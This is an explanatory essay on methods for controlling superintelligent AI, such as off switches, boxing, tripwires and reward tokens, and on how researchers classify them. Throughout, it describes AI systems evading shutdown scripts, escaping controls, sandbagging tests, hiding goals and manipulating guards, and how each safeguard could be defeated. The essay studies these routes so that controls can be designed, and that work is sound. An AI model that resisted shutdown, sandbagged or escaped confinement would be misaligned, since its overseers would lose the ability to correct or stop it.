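# Ways of controlling superintelligent AI and what they assume about its abilities

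## The control problem and the abilities it presupposes

The control problem is how the makers of an AI more capable than themselves can ensure that it does not act against their interests. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave it a chapter in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and much later writing on the subject borrows or disputes his vocabulary. Some proposed solutions limit what the AI can do, others shape what it wants, and others have people or machines monitor and correct it. All of them rest on a capability assumption, which is what the proposer takes for granted about how able the AI is, at which tasks, how fast it improves and what resources it commands. For example, a sealed-off computer that would contain an AI with mediocre hacking skills may not contain one with excellent skills, and people who recommend this method do not always specify how skilled they assume the AI to be.

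### A principal weaker than its agent

Bostrom framed the control problem in the terms economists use for delegation, in which a principal engages an agent to act on the principal's behalf. John Danaher, in a 2014 commentary on Bostrom's chapter for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), illustrates this with a house purchase. A busy buyer sends someone else to view houses and negotiate. The agent wants the fee and won't have to live in the house, and only he knows how many houses he visited. Trouble arises because the agent's interests differ from the buyer's and he has information the buyer lacks. Shareholders have the same problem with company managers, and they reduce it by paying the managers in stock and inspecting their work.

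According to Bostrom, an AI project contains two principal-agent relationships. The sponsors have to get their engineers to do what they are paying for, which is an ordinary difficulty. The engineers then have to get the AI to do what they built it for, but the AI may come to understand the task and the people who set it better than they do. Bostrom uses the name "control problem" only for this second relationship. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) applies the same framework to existing agents built on language models, citing evidence that they sometimes secretly pursue their own goals.

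Economics offers limited help here. Carlier and Davidson (2020), in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI*, searched extensively for models in which the principal is less rational than the agent, and asked several contract theorists, but found only two papers. Most of the remaining literature assumes that the principal knows every action open to the agent and that some institution will enforce the contract. Both assumptions are in doubt when the agent is a very capable AI. They asked the economist Daniel Garrett about a hypothetical AI that controls the climate. He described a principal who rewards the AI for reducing carbon dioxide and thinks that carbon sequestration is the only way to do it. If she overlooks a chemical reaction that would also reduce carbon dioxide but would indirectly kill everyone, she could end up rewarding the AI for killing everyone. Garrett suggests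 that economists have seen little reason to study this perverse incentive because it follows so directly from the set-up.

Carlier and Davidson still see some use in the analogy with hired help. Contracts could bind AIs that are about as smart as people, or AIs that other powerful AIs help to police, and competition among easily copied AIs might limit how much any one of them can extract. The analogy is therefore a fair guide up to some level of ability, but becomes less reliable beyond it.

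### Takeover and decisive strategic advantage

In a takeover, an AI or a group of AIs seizes power from humans against their will. In the classic scenario, it does so by gaining what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology and other assets large enough for "complete world domination". The result could be a singleton, Bostrom's earlier term, from *What is a Singleton?* (2005), for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top that can prevent any threat to its own supremacy. Nobody could impose controls on an AI in that position, so Bostrom insists that its makers put them in place before it becomes superintelligent.

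Such an advantage depends on the opposition. *Decisive strategic advantage*, a topic guide entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, notes that a technology sufficient to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. It adds that dominating the world may be much harder than destroying it, because a dominant power may have to be safe from future attacks as well as present ones. An AI could therefore do catastrophic harm without a decisive strategic advantage.

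In a February 2025 essay, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines how much of the traditional case for worry depends on the assumption that a superintelligent AI could take over the world very easily and by a wide variety of routes. Such an AI would have little reason to fear failure, and if it had inhibitions about some methods, it could probably find others. It would only have to value having taken over more than its best alternative. That condition is fairly easy to meet, because power is useful for almost any goal (an idea known as instrumental convergence). If takeover would not be easy, the case for worry also depends on how likely the attempt is to fail, how bad failure would be for the AI, what it would have to do along the way, and how well it could do by behaving.

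Carlsmith finds the assumption "disturbingly plausible" if AI abilities escalate very rapidly, but far from obvious. The first superintelligence would arrive in a world that already had many somewhat weaker AIs, some at rival companies and some in the same laboratory, where people would probably have set them to work on security. His broader concern is a condition he calls global vulnerability, in which humans stay in charge only because their AIs choose not to seek power or because active restraints on those AIs hold. This can happen with many AIs, none of them dominant, and he expects it to be much harder to avoid.

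### Human-level AI and superintelligence

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, gives the most concrete working definitions. It defines human-level AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), as a system that performs about as well as the median human on most cognitive tasks. Current models already beat people at many things, so Genewein and colleagues expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks from the start.

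They set a far higher bar for superintelligence, which must outperform large groups of human experts at virtually every task people care about. They ask the reader to imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts, roughly an entire specialised research field, working on a single problem for ten years. A superintelligence reliably does better than that group in perhaps a tenth of the time or less. With 20,000 experts, this means improving on 200,000 person-years of skilled work within about a year.

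The imaginary experts have only the technology of 2010, because better tools improve human performance and would keep raising the standard. Without this limit, a team of humans could match any superintelligence by first building one and then giving it the question. Genewein and colleagues also consider a stricter definition, under which a system qualifies only if adding a large group of humans to it would make practically no difference to the results. They decide against it, partly because people might wrongly conclude from it that humans would have nothing left to do.

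Many people use the word "superintelligence" more loosely. Bostrom's book describes an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest, which leaves open whether the comparison is with one gifted person or with an institution. Genewein and colleagues model their definitions on a scale of AI levels whose top level is a system that outperforms individual experts. They also grant that a system merely equal to human experts across a broad range of tasks would arguably be a form of superintelligence. Two people who disagree about whether a safeguard could hold a superintelligence may therefore have very different systems in mind. One may be thinking of a system that is better than any individual at everything, and the other of a system equivalent to a whole research field working at ten times its normal speed. The laws of physics would still limit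 what either system could do.

Some arguments that AI is dangerous don't depend on either machine. Carlsmith's earlier report, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), sets its threshold at systems that outperform the best humans at some set of tasks that confer significant power in today's world. An AI could meet that threshold and still be poor at many other tasks.

### AI in late 2026

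Today's AI systems are very uneven in ability. Genewein and colleagues, whose report covers work up to November 2026, give examples of people using them to prove that solutions to the forced Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can blow up in finite time, propose a computer-checkable proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture about quantum speed-ups, translate a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks, and find and draft patches for nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel. They name continual learning (learning after training has ended), very long tasks and robust planning as clear weaknesses. By their definitions, today's models are superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough to count as human-level AI, and far from superintelligence. These models can still do harm. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before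 disaster strikes* (2026), AI agents escaped their intended controls earlier that year and worked together to compromise the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

### Four questions about an off switch

A capability assumption specifies how able the AI is, at which tasks, how fast it improves, and what resources it has. Each of these can vary independently. An off switch is about the simplest possible safeguard, so it is a convenient example for showing how each one affects whether a safeguard works.

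Many people think an off switch would be enough to control a superintelligent AI, but the usual reply is that the AI would have a motive to disable it. *Superintelligence 13*, a reading guide to Bostrom's book, quotes the reviewer Brian Clegg, who felt that Bostrom had neglected the basics of pulling the plug, "if necessary by shutting down the power station". Conitzer (2026) explains the motive in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*: a machine with the objective of fetching coffee acquires the subgoal of disabling its off switch, since it can't fetch coffee once it is off.

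Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, doubts this argument because an AI may have several goals, including respect for human preferences, and the goals that favour staying on need not outweigh the others. He also finds the experiments inconclusive. In the most comprehensive one he reviews, the three most capable of thirteen models got around a shutdown script in 88% to 95% of runs. A plain instruction to allow the shutdown reduced the rate to 2% or less for two of the three, and a team at Google DeepMind eliminated the behaviour in three leading models by explaining more clearly how to comply. These are good reasons to doubt that every capable AI will resist shutdown. If one does try to stay on, whether the switch works depends on the four answers.

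An off switch works on an AI that cannot plan beyond its next step, whatever the AI would prefer. Current models understand stop orders and mostly obey them. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) sent such orders to seven models in the middle of software tasks, along with a way to verify that the order was genuine, and found overall non-compliance of between 0.8% and 3.6% across three settings. On the two benchmarks they used, the models that disobeyed mostly carried on with the task, which an operator can stop by killing the process. The switch is no use against an AI that can alter the shutdown mechanism and is shrewd enough to obey every order until it has done so.

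Whether an AI could prevent people from switching it off depends on which tasks it is good at. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that surpassed human players at the board game Go, could not affect its own power supply with any move. The relevant skills are breaking into computers if software operates the switch, and persuasion and deceit if a person does. A system could excel at these and still fall short of human-level AI overall. The Linux result is therefore a little worrying, because the flaws were of the kind that let a program give itself permissions nobody granted it.

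Somebody has to notice a reason to press the off switch in time, which is harder if the AI improves quickly. Conitzer points out that any plan to test an AI for dangerous abilities and shut it down if it has them may come too late if the AI can already prevent its shutdown when the tests reveal the danger. With slow improvement, several rounds of tests will fall between the first warning signs and the point when the AI can prevent shutdown, but with a sudden jump there may be none.

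Genewein and colleagues estimate that "effective compute" grows roughly tenfold a year, by multiplying yearly gains of 1.5 times from better hardware, 2.5 times from larger investment and 3 times from more efficient algorithms. The effect on ability is much less certain. If each further step in ability takes ten times as much compute as the last, ability rises by about one step a year. If ability grows in proportion to compute, it rises tenfold a year, and AI that speeds up AI research could push the rate higher still. A testing schedule that is ample for the slower rate could miss important changes at the faster one.

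The AI's speed also matters. Axios reports that when an alarm goes off at OpenAI, responders have to pause the agent's activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. An AI working at ten times human speed would do five hours of human work in that time.

Whether operators can switch off an AI depends partly on the hardware it can use. A switch on one server stops whatever runs on that server, but the strongest systems already run across many computers, so, as Axios puts it, "There's no single plug to pull." An AI with the right access could also copy itself exactly, memory included, to other machines. If it controls only the hardware its operators gave it, Clegg's remedy works, but it also cuts off everyone else who depends on the power station. If a copy is running somewhere the operators don't know about, they can't tell which power station to shut down.

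A runaway AI system would probably also have more places to hide as computing gets cheaper. Genewein and colleagues estimate, conservatively, that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold each year. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years. By then, a small firm might be able to afford to run a system that only a government or a giant company could house now.

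Ability matters even when the AI has a reason to leave its off switch alone. *The Veto Variable* (2026) summarises the off-switch game, a mathematical model by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues in which an AI is unsure what its true objective is. Such an AI benefits from keeping the switch working, because a human pressing it is evidence that continuing would be a mistake. This incentive can vanish once the AI has another source for the same information. It may then prefer to disable the switch, find out for itself, and then decide whether to stop. A more capable AI is likely to have more such sources.

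## How researchers have classified control methods

Researchers have proposed many safeguards, including an off switch. Since about 2010, they have repeatedly classified these proposals, but seldom by the same principle. Some separate methods that act inside the AI from methods that act around it. Others separate methods that target its abilities from methods that target its goals, or group methods by the project stage at which engineers apply them.

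The principle used to classify control methods matters in practice because people use these lists to check that a plan contains more than one kind of safeguard. Suppose a company relies on a sealed computer, a filter on the AI's messages and a rule against connecting it to the internet. These look like different kinds of safeguard, but they all depend on the AI having modest powers of persuasion, and all three could fail if it persuaded one employee to plug in a network cable.

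A useful classification would put every control method in exactly one class and specify how capable an AI each class can handle. None of the best-known schemes does both.

### Inside the AI and outside it

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) draws one of the earliest distinctions, between internal and external constraints on AI. He examines the statistician I. J. Good's argument that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, so each generation could build a more intelligent one. He then considers how designers might constrain such machines. Internal constraints concern the AI's make-up, including its cognitive capacities and values, while external constraints concern its relations with people, such as what it can observe and affect.

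Chalmers's main example of an external constraint is a "leakproof" simulated world. *The leakproof singularity* (2009), a blogger's report of a talk he gave that year, lists the rules: create the AI inside a simulation, give it no "red pills" (a reference to *The Matrix*), allow no external input, and go slow. Chalmers thought simulated evolution was the most plausible route to superintelligence and a simulation the safest place for it. In the paper he concedes that a perfectly leakproof world would be pointless, since the people outside have to observe the AI to get anything from it.

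The division is based on location, so it groups some very different methods together. Engineers might remove everything an AI knows about breaking into computers, or they might give it an aversion to doing so. Both are internal constraints, but an AI with the aversion still has the skill, while an AI without the knowledge might still want to break in and later learn how.

In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) analyse and criticise various ways of controlling an Oracle AI, which acts in the world only by answering questions. They find that even this narrow approach presents considerable challenges. An Oracle is defined by the range of actions open to it, so it can still be superintelligent.

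An Oracle could fall on either side of Chalmers's distinction between external and internal constraints, depending on why it only answers questions. The constraint is external if its builders gave it no other way to affect the world, and internal if it has no desire to do anything else. The two kinds of Oracle would behave differently only if they gained another way to affect the world, such as a network connection left open by accident.

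### A class for society

*Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015), written before Bostrom's book appeared, surveyed the field's existing proposals and sorted them into societal proposals, external constraints on an AI's behaviour, and designs that make an AI safe internally. The societal class contains measures that act on people. It includes regulation and outright bans, so it covers measures that prevent anyone from building a dangerous AI.

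It also includes merging with machines, which has little in common with regulation. Most control methods try to limit an AI or improve its goals, but people who merged with machines would be trying to keep up with the AI. This would address the principal's weakness in the delegation problem Bostrom described.

Sotala and Yampolskiy classify confinement as an external constraint and Oracle AI as an internal design, although anyone who built an Oracle would presumably confine it as well.

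For the medium term, Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey recommends regulation, merging with machines, confinement, Oracle AI and deliberate weaknesses in the AI's motivation. For the long term, it recommends human-like architectures and value learning, in which the AI learns what people value. Both long-term choices are internal designs, and confinement is no longer included.

Dates are a poor substitute for levels of ability, so this classification indicates ability only roughly, and only if later AIs are more capable. The survey opens with predictions that human-level AI will arrive within twenty to one hundred years, so a method suited to "the medium term" could be obsolete on one forecast and premature on another.

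### Ability and motive

Bostrom's 2014 scheme has been the most influential. It rests on the observation that an AI will act against its makers only if it is both able and willing to. Bostrom therefore divides control methods into capability control, which limits what the AI can do, and motivation selection, which shapes its goals.

Bostrom lists four methods of capability control: boxing (confinement), incentive methods (giving the AI reasons to cooperate), stunting (restricting the AI's faculties or information) and tripwires (tests that trigger a shutdown). His four methods of motivation selection are direct specification (writing out rules or goals), domesticity (limiting the AI's ambitions), indirect normativity (giving it a procedure for finding the right values) and augmentation (enhancing a system whose motives are already acceptable).

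Bostrom's classes don't line up with Chalmers's. Boxing is external and stunting is internal, but Bostrom counts both as capability control. His classes also distinguish an AI that lacks hacking skills from one that dislikes hacking, which Chalmers's cannot do.

Incentive methods are hard to classify. A reward for good behaviour changes which action best serves the AI's values, without changing what it ultimately values or removing any of its abilities. Bostrom places incentive methods under capability control, but a reward has no effect unless the AI wants it, so they depend on motive at least as much as on ability.

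Bostrom regards capability control, one of his classes, as at best temporary and auxiliary, because a superintelligence that people intend to let out eventually will need acceptable motives. This judgement covers the whole class, so it doesn't show at what level of ability a particular box or tripwire would fail.

### The best rogue option against the best alternative

Carlsmith's scheme, published in 2024 and revised in 2025, deals better with incentives. He assumes that an AI goes rogue, seeking power its makers did not intend it to have, when it prefers its best rogue option to its best non-rogue option. Motivation control changes how the AI values those options, and option control changes the options themselves.

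How appealing an AI finds going rogue depends on its chance of success and its motives. Carlsmith distinguishes ambition (how much the AI wants the power), inhibition (how much it dislikes the means) and failure aversion (how much it dislikes what happens if it fails). The appeal of not going rogue depends on what the AI can expect if it behaves and how satisfied it is with that.

Some invented numbers show how these fit together. Suppose an AI values having taken over at 100, a failed attempt at 0 and continued good behaviour at 40, and believes an attempt has a 50% chance of success. Going rogue is worth 50 to it on average, so it goes rogue. Its makers can reverse this decision in several ways:

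- Better security that cuts the chance of success to 30% reduces the value of an attempt to 30.
- A reward that raises the value of good behaviour to 60 makes behaving the better choice.
- Weaker ambition, with the value of a successful takeover down to 70, reduces the value of an attempt to 35.
- A stronger aversion to failure, with a failed attempt worth −30, has the same effect.
- An inhibition about the means, such as a dislike of deceit, has the same effect again if it takes 15 off the value of the attempt.

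Now suppose the AI is much more capable and has a 95% chance of success, so an attempt is worth 95. The aversion to failure that was enough before now lowers this only to 93.5, because failure is so unlikely. A reward would have to make good behaviour worth more than 95, almost as much as ruling the world. Ambition and inhibition would also have to change by more than before, but their effects don't shrink as success becomes more certain. This is the argument for relying on motives once an AI is very powerful.

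Carlsmith divides option control into restricting rogue options and improving the alternative, which he calls rewarding cooperation. Rogue options depend on the AI's capabilities and its environment, so restricting them means changing one or the other. He divides the environment into the local part, such as the computers at an AI laboratory, and the rest of the world. He also separates oversight from other kinds of hardening. In a prison, the guards provide oversight because they notice and respond to what prisoners do, while the bars are another kind of hardening.

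Carlsmith uses "capability control" more narrowly than Bostrom's book does, reserving it for limits on the AI's own abilities. A sealed room is capability control for Bostrom but environmental control for Carlsmith, because it doesn't change the AI's abilities.

Carlsmith ties his branches to levels of ability more closely than the earlier authors do. A system worse than people at an important cognitive task isn't a superintelligence, so the definition rules out some limits on capabilities. Limits could still matter at the margin, since it might make a difference how a superintelligence's hacking compares with defences built by somewhat weaker AIs.

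Environmental control could in principle restrain a superintelligence, but he expects this to require safe access to superhuman work from other sources. This is because the AI might use strategies that people could neither think of in advance nor recognise while they were under way. He therefore considers option control most promising for systems short of superintelligence, and thinks a mature science of motivation control will probably be necessary by the time anyone builds a superintelligence.

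### Stages of a project

The *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) is a research agenda from a 2025 conference of more than 100 participants from 11 countries. It aims to show funders and governments where safety research is most needed. It follows the life of an AI system, dividing technical research into risk assessment, development and control. Risk assessment means estimating how likely and how severe a harm is, development means building a trustworthy system, and control means monitoring the system and intervening afterwards. "Control" in this sense is only one part of what Bostrom means by the control problem.

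Song and colleagues acknowledge that the areas overlap, and give the example of a filter that blocks questions about biological weapons. Whether it belongs to development or control depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. If the language model alone is the system, the filter is a control placed around it. If the system includes the filter, then building the filter is part of development. (Their caption actually assigns the filter to development and risk assessment, but this looks like a slip, since the preceding sentence is about development and control.)

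The 2026 edition has four areas. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) made societal resilience, which means preparing society for failures, a separate area because growing misuse and malfunctions had shown that prevention alone was not enough. Examples include patching critical software faster and screening orders for synthetic DNA. They also moved monitoring of the wider AI ecosystem from control to resilience.

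Some other topics moved between stages with less explanation. The 2025 edition lists containment under control, while the 2026 edition discusses "sandboxing", which limits the ways an agent can affect the world, under development. Research on whether a model's written reasoning faithfully reflects how it reached its answer moved from development to control. Both moves are defensible, because a scheme organised by stages has to classify a safeguard either by when people make it or by when they use it. Engineers build a sandbox before they run the agent, for example, but it restricts the agent while the agent is running.

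Within development, both editions distinguish three kinds of ability: autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth of scope) and intelligence (competence at a task). They treat systems that combine all three as the hardest to control. AlphaFold, a program that predicts protein structures, is highly intelligent in one domain but has neither autonomy nor generality. A robotic lawn mower has only autonomy. Song and colleagues match each property with a way to limit it: building systems with little agency, removing risky domains of knowledge, or capping competence.

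This helps clarify Carlsmith's point about definitions. A superintelligence must have generality and intelligence, so a machine with a strict limit on either is not a superintelligence. A superintelligence doesn't need much autonomy, so a superintelligent Oracle is at least a coherent idea.

### Six methods in six schemes

The classification of an off switch depends on the scheme. Chalmers's scheme and Sotala and Yampolskiy's both make it an external control, because it lies outside the AI's design. In Bostrom's scheme it is a form of capability control and most closely resembles a tripwire, although a person might press it without any automatic test. It may also work as an incentive, if an AI that knows about the switch behaves better in order to stay on.

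Carlsmith treats the off switch as part of the environment and says it lowers the chance that a rogue attempt succeeds. Song and colleagues list off switches under control, as a conventional method of intervention, but they discuss AIs that try to prevent their own shutdown under a separate heading on controlling very powerful systems. The 2026 edition has no entry for off switches in its main report, but a companion report on AI agents covers them under the principle of interruptibility. This principle requires that people can pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions, and that the agent cannot tamper with the mechanism.

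The table classifies this method and five others. No author discusses all six, so some entries apply an author's definitions to a method the author did not classify.

| Method | Chalmers | Sotala and Yampolskiy | Bostrom | Carlsmith | Song and colleagues | Bengio and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch | External | External | Capability control (close to a tripwire) | Option control (environment) | Control | Companion report only |
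| Removal of dangerous knowledge | Internal | Internal | Capability control (stunting) | Option control (capabilities) | Development | Development |
| Rewards for cooperation | External | External or societal | Capability control (incentive methods) | Option control (better alternative) | None | Societal resilience, in part |
| AI-assisted review of outputs | External or internal | External or internal | Capability control or motivation selection | Option control (oversight) or motivation control | Control | Control |
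| Training to accept correction | Internal | Internal | Motivation selection | Motivation control | Control, though the training is development | No entry of its own |
| Treaty against training | None | Societal | None | None | Out of scope | Out of scope |

### Methods without a place

Only Sotala and Yampolskiy include a class that covers treaties in which governments agree not to train AIs above a certain size. Chalmers, Bostrom and Carlsmith classify ways to make an AI safe, assuming somebody builds it. Such a treaty restricts the people building AI, so it falls outside what Bostrom calls the control problem.

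It is reasonable to limit a classification in this way, as long as readers do not treat it as a complete list of choices. Someone who chose a policy only from Bostrom's eight methods would not consider leaving the machine unbuilt. This omission matters most if all eight fail above some level of ability, because a treaty against building the machine could then be the only safeguard left.

Both editions of the Singapore Consensus exclude research on AI policy, so they have no category for treaties, but they include technology that would help to enforce one. Bengio and colleagues describe hardware that could certify who is running what on AI chips, where, and how much, without revealing the details to outsiders. They classify this hardware under control, and the monitoring of cloud computing under societal resilience. Carlsmith's broader environment would also cover some of this technology,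 because he counts monitoring the world's computing for rogue AI activity as a form of oversight.

Rewards for cooperation have no clear place in the 2025 agenda. The 2026 edition discusses reputation systems, contracts and other institutions that would encourage "otherwise self-interested agents" to cooperate. This covers an agent doing business in the wider economy, but not obviously a developer that promises its own AI something in return for honest work, the case that most interests Carlsmith.

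Training to accept correction, or corrigibility, has an entry in 2025 but not in 2026, where the nearest equivalent is again interruptibility. The companion report recommends that developers build shutdown mechanisms outside the agent's reasoning loop, so that stopping the agent doesn't depend on its consent. Corrigibility research tries to produce an agent that would consent. The two approaches complement each other, so an agenda with only one of them has a gap, which readers can't see from its headings.

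### Methods with two places

Most of the schemes put AI-assisted review in two classes because it can limit what the AI can do and also shape the AI's goals. It limits the AI when the reviewer blocks a harmful output, and it shapes the AI's goals if developers also use the reviewer's verdicts in training. Carlsmith says that recognising bad behaviour in order to stop it is much like evaluating behaviour accurately in order to train on it.

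This overlap could mislead someone counting safeguards. A developer might claim one safeguard from each class, a filter that stops deceptive answers and training that makes the AI honest, when both depend on the same reviewer. If the reviewer misses a certain kind of deceit, the filter lets it through and the training may reward it. Both safeguards would then fail together, probably because the AI had become better at deceit.

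Training an AI to accept correction has two places in the 2025 agenda for a different reason. It happens during development, but its purpose is to let authorised people change the AI's goals or shut it down later. Song and colleagues classify it by that purpose and put it under control. In Bostrom's and Carlsmith's classifications, it belongs with methods that shape the AI's motives. That is more informative here, because whether the training works depends on what the AI has actually learned to want.

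Rewards fit poorly in the one place Bostrom's scheme gives them. Carlsmith's extra branch is clearly better because it makes explicit that a reward works by changing the AI's alternatives, and that how large the reward must be depends on how good the AI's rogue option is. Of the schemes discussed here, his helps most in working out why a method might fail. Its classes still overlap, but this is tolerable because he expects developers to combine them.

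### What each scheme assumes about ability

Chalmers describes a superintelligence as at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. However, he applies his two classes to AI in general, and they don't indicate which constraints would still work as AI advanced from human level to superintelligence.

Sotala and Yampolskiy discuss AIs that perform at or above the human level in a wide variety of domains, and for simplicity they distinguish these only from narrow systems. They describe two routes to danger, one gradual and one sudden. In the gradual one, society hands over more and more decisions to AIs until it can no longer easily replace them. In the sudden one, AIs quickly become far more numerous or intelligent because of a conceptual breakthrough, faster hardware, or self-improving software. Regulators might keep up with the gradual route but might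 have little time to respond to the sudden one. Sotala and Yampolskiy use the same three classes for both routes.

The Singapore agendas define superintelligence as AI that can do any cognitive work far beyond human level. Song and colleagues separate conventional methods, which engineers can easily add to many types of AI regardless of intelligence, from research on very powerful systems that may try to undermine control. The distinction is useful, but a method that is easy to add, such as an off switch, may still fail against a very capable AI.

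They also cite Ashby's law of requisite variety, a principle from cybernetics. As they state it, safety guarantees are generally possible only if a control system is at least as complex as the system it controls. They conclude that the speed, expertise and reliability of human operators will set some natural limits on which AIs people could control, even with help from other AIs. They leave open how to measure those limits, so developers cannot yet use the law to decide when to stop relying on a given method.

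The 2026 companion report is narrower, covering agents that are compromised, misused or malfunctioning, and sets out ten principles for managing them. Bengio and colleagues warn that a sufficiently capable agent may resist shutdown to preserve its goals, but they explicitly exclude agents that function exactly as engineered and effectively pursue misaligned goals. An operator who followed all ten principles would still need other reasons to believe that an agent had acceptable goals, or that it was not capable enough to act effectively on bad ones.

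## Limiting what an AI can do

An operator who is unsure of an AI's goals can still try to limit the damage it could do if those goals are bad. Bostrom's four methods of capability control share this aim. In his IEET commentary, Danaher describes the drawbacks of each method and why Bostrom expects it to fail against a sufficiently capable AI. Bostrom's reasons show which skills an AI would need to defeat a method, but not how strong those skills would have to be.

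### Boxing and stunting

Boxing restricts the channels through which an AI receives information and acts. The output channels could be anything from a text screen to an account on a stock exchange. Physical containment keeps the machine in a sealed place, without robotic arms or other equipment it could use to act on the world. Informational containment limits what information passes in and out, for example by keeping the AI off the internet. In the most extreme version, people type questions and the AI answers only yes or no.

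Boxing can make an AI much less useful, because the outputs that make it dangerous are often the ones people want from it. A machine that only answers yes or no can't run a laboratory or manage a project, and sponsors who paid for more may not accept that. Bostrom also worries that a physical box could have unforeseen flaws and give its builders a false sense of security. Informational containment relies on the people who handle the messages, so he expects it to fail once the AI is good enough at manipulating them. That depends on the AI's skill at persuasion rather than its general intelligence, so a box might hold an AI that is brilliant at physics and hopeless with people, but it would not hold a skilled manipulator that is bad at physics.

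Stunting weakens the AI itself, for example by running it on slow hardware, giving it little memory, or restricting the data it learns from. Bostrom sees a dilemma because an AI with too few of these limits may overcome them, but too many would make it just another piece of ordinary software. Slow hardware gives supervisors more time but doesn't make the AI's plans any worse.

Restricting data is the most selective kind of stunting. Bostrom's example is an AI that knows only facts about peptide chemistry. He expects this to fail once the AI can work out the missing facts, either from clues in the data or by reasoning alone. Developers today can leave a subject out of the training data or try to remove the AI's knowledge of it afterwards, and researchers call this removal unlearning. Carlsmith warns that the AI may end up with the knowledge anyway, by generalising from other skills or inferring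 it from other sources.

### Tripwires

Tripwires shut the project down if they detect danger, but they do not limit the AI's abilities. Behavioural tripwires detect attempts to escape from a box. Ability tripwires are regular tests that stop the project if the AI gains a new skill, improves suspiciously fast or approaches a set threshold. Content tripwires monitor the AI's internal processing, for example for changes in how it represents its goals.

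The main drawback is interruption, and developers whose project keeps shutting down may lose patience and relax the tests. Ability tripwires also depend on the AI showing what it can do. An AI that recognises a test may underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Carlsmith suggests predicting an AI's skills from its training and its other abilities, and treating a score far below the prediction as a warning. How well this check works depends on how accurate the predictions are.

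Stopping the AI also has to be safe. Carlsmith gives the extreme example of an AI fighting a war, where freezing it might let the enemy invade. Operators in that position might ignore a tripwire even if it worked.

### Rewards for good behaviour

Incentive methods fit awkwardly among limits on ability because they depend heavily on what the AI wants. In the proposal that Danaher considers most interesting, engineers build an AI whose final goal is to receive secret strings of numbers, which Bostrom calls cryptographic reward tokens. They create the tokens before building the AI, store them securely, and arrange to destroy them if the AI ever tries to seize them. The first token gives the AI 99% of all the satisfaction it could ever have, the second gives it 99% of what remains, and so on.

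Suppose 100 units of satisfaction remain, with the next token worth 99 and all later tokens together worth 1. In Bostrom's example, the AI believes that it has at least a 2% risk of losing the next token if it misbehaves and a risk below 1% if it cooperates. If it can't make up for a lost token later, it loses about 1 unit on average by misbehaving. The most it could gain is the 1 unit from later tokens, and it would probably get most of that by cooperating anyway, so it cooperates.

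This scheme works only if the engineers can make the AI want tokens above all else, which is already motivation selection. It also assumes that the AI cannot take the tokens safely. The 2% is the AI's own estimate, and it would fall as the AI became better at theft. Bostrom adds that the AI might distrust the people who administer the tokens, or worry about who will replace them, and take dangerous precautions to protect its supply. Those people might also be unable to tell whether the AI's work was good for them.

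Carlsmith's version, which rewards the AI for cooperating, doesn't try to change the AI's motives, so the developer has to find out what the AI wants. This is difficult if the AI may be hiding its goals. One answer is to promise to keep a copy of the AI and examine its motives later with better tools.

The reward must also favour good behaviour over bad. A developer could reward an AI for reporting misconduct by itself or other AIs, if the report contains evidence people can check. Even unconditional benefits, such as legal protections for all AIs, may help. These protections are worth more to an AI that behaves, because the legal order that grants them probably wouldn't survive a successful takeover.

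The AI also has to believe the offer. People have already made false offers to AIs, sometimes in experiments, so later AIs have reason to be suspicious. Carlsmith suggests setting up a special channel that staff never use to deceive the AI. He is still fairly optimistic on this point because a very capable AI should be good at recognising a true promise, so this is one of the few cases where greater ability makes a control method easier to use.

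The size of the reward is a bigger problem. A modest reward could satisfy an AI whose wants are limited, but an AI that always wants more might hold out for a large share of the world's resources. Other AIs planning a takeover might also offer the AI a better deal. Rewarding the AI with resources or freedom may also undo some of the developer's other restrictions.

All these difficulties arise only if the developer has something to bargain with. A sufficiently dominant superintelligence could simply take whatever people offered it. Carlsmith is therefore most hopeful about rewards for early, weaker AIs that are badly placed to seize power. He is very wary of threatening AIs with punishment, partly for moral reasons and partly because threats between powerful agents could lead to terrible destruction.

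### Whether confinement must fail in time

Many writers on the control problem regard confinement as a temporary measure at best. Carlsmith quotes Bostrom's summary: "sooner or later, it will out." The argument has three premises:

1. A superintelligence can find strategies that people could neither think of in advance nor recognise while they were under way.
2. A useful AI must have some channel to the world.
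3. Given enough time, one of those strategies will succeed through that channel.

Confinement therefore eventually fails if the AI wants to get out and can outwit its guards. This claim doesn't rely on the mathematical proof that no general procedure can guarantee containment.

Carlsmith finds it extremely plausible that such superhuman strategies exist. He also points out that a defender can lose to an opponent of equal skill. He imagines two equally good robbers, one guarding a painting in a museum and the other trying to steal it. The guard may realise that he can't block all the countless ways to take the painting, most of which look innocent until it is too late.

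This example depends on the building, however, because a guard has a much easier job in a vault with one door. Intelligence helps an AI find a way out only if one exists. In *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, Luuk (2026) replies similarly to the claim that every complex system has a flaw a superintelligence would find. The AI would have to locate the flaw, get the information and access it needed, and act before anyone responded, and whether it could depends on the system. Luuk concedes that if the claim is true, restrictions are ultimately futile and only good motives are left. The first premise is therefore most convincing for large, complicated systems, which unfortunately include the computer networks of AI companies.

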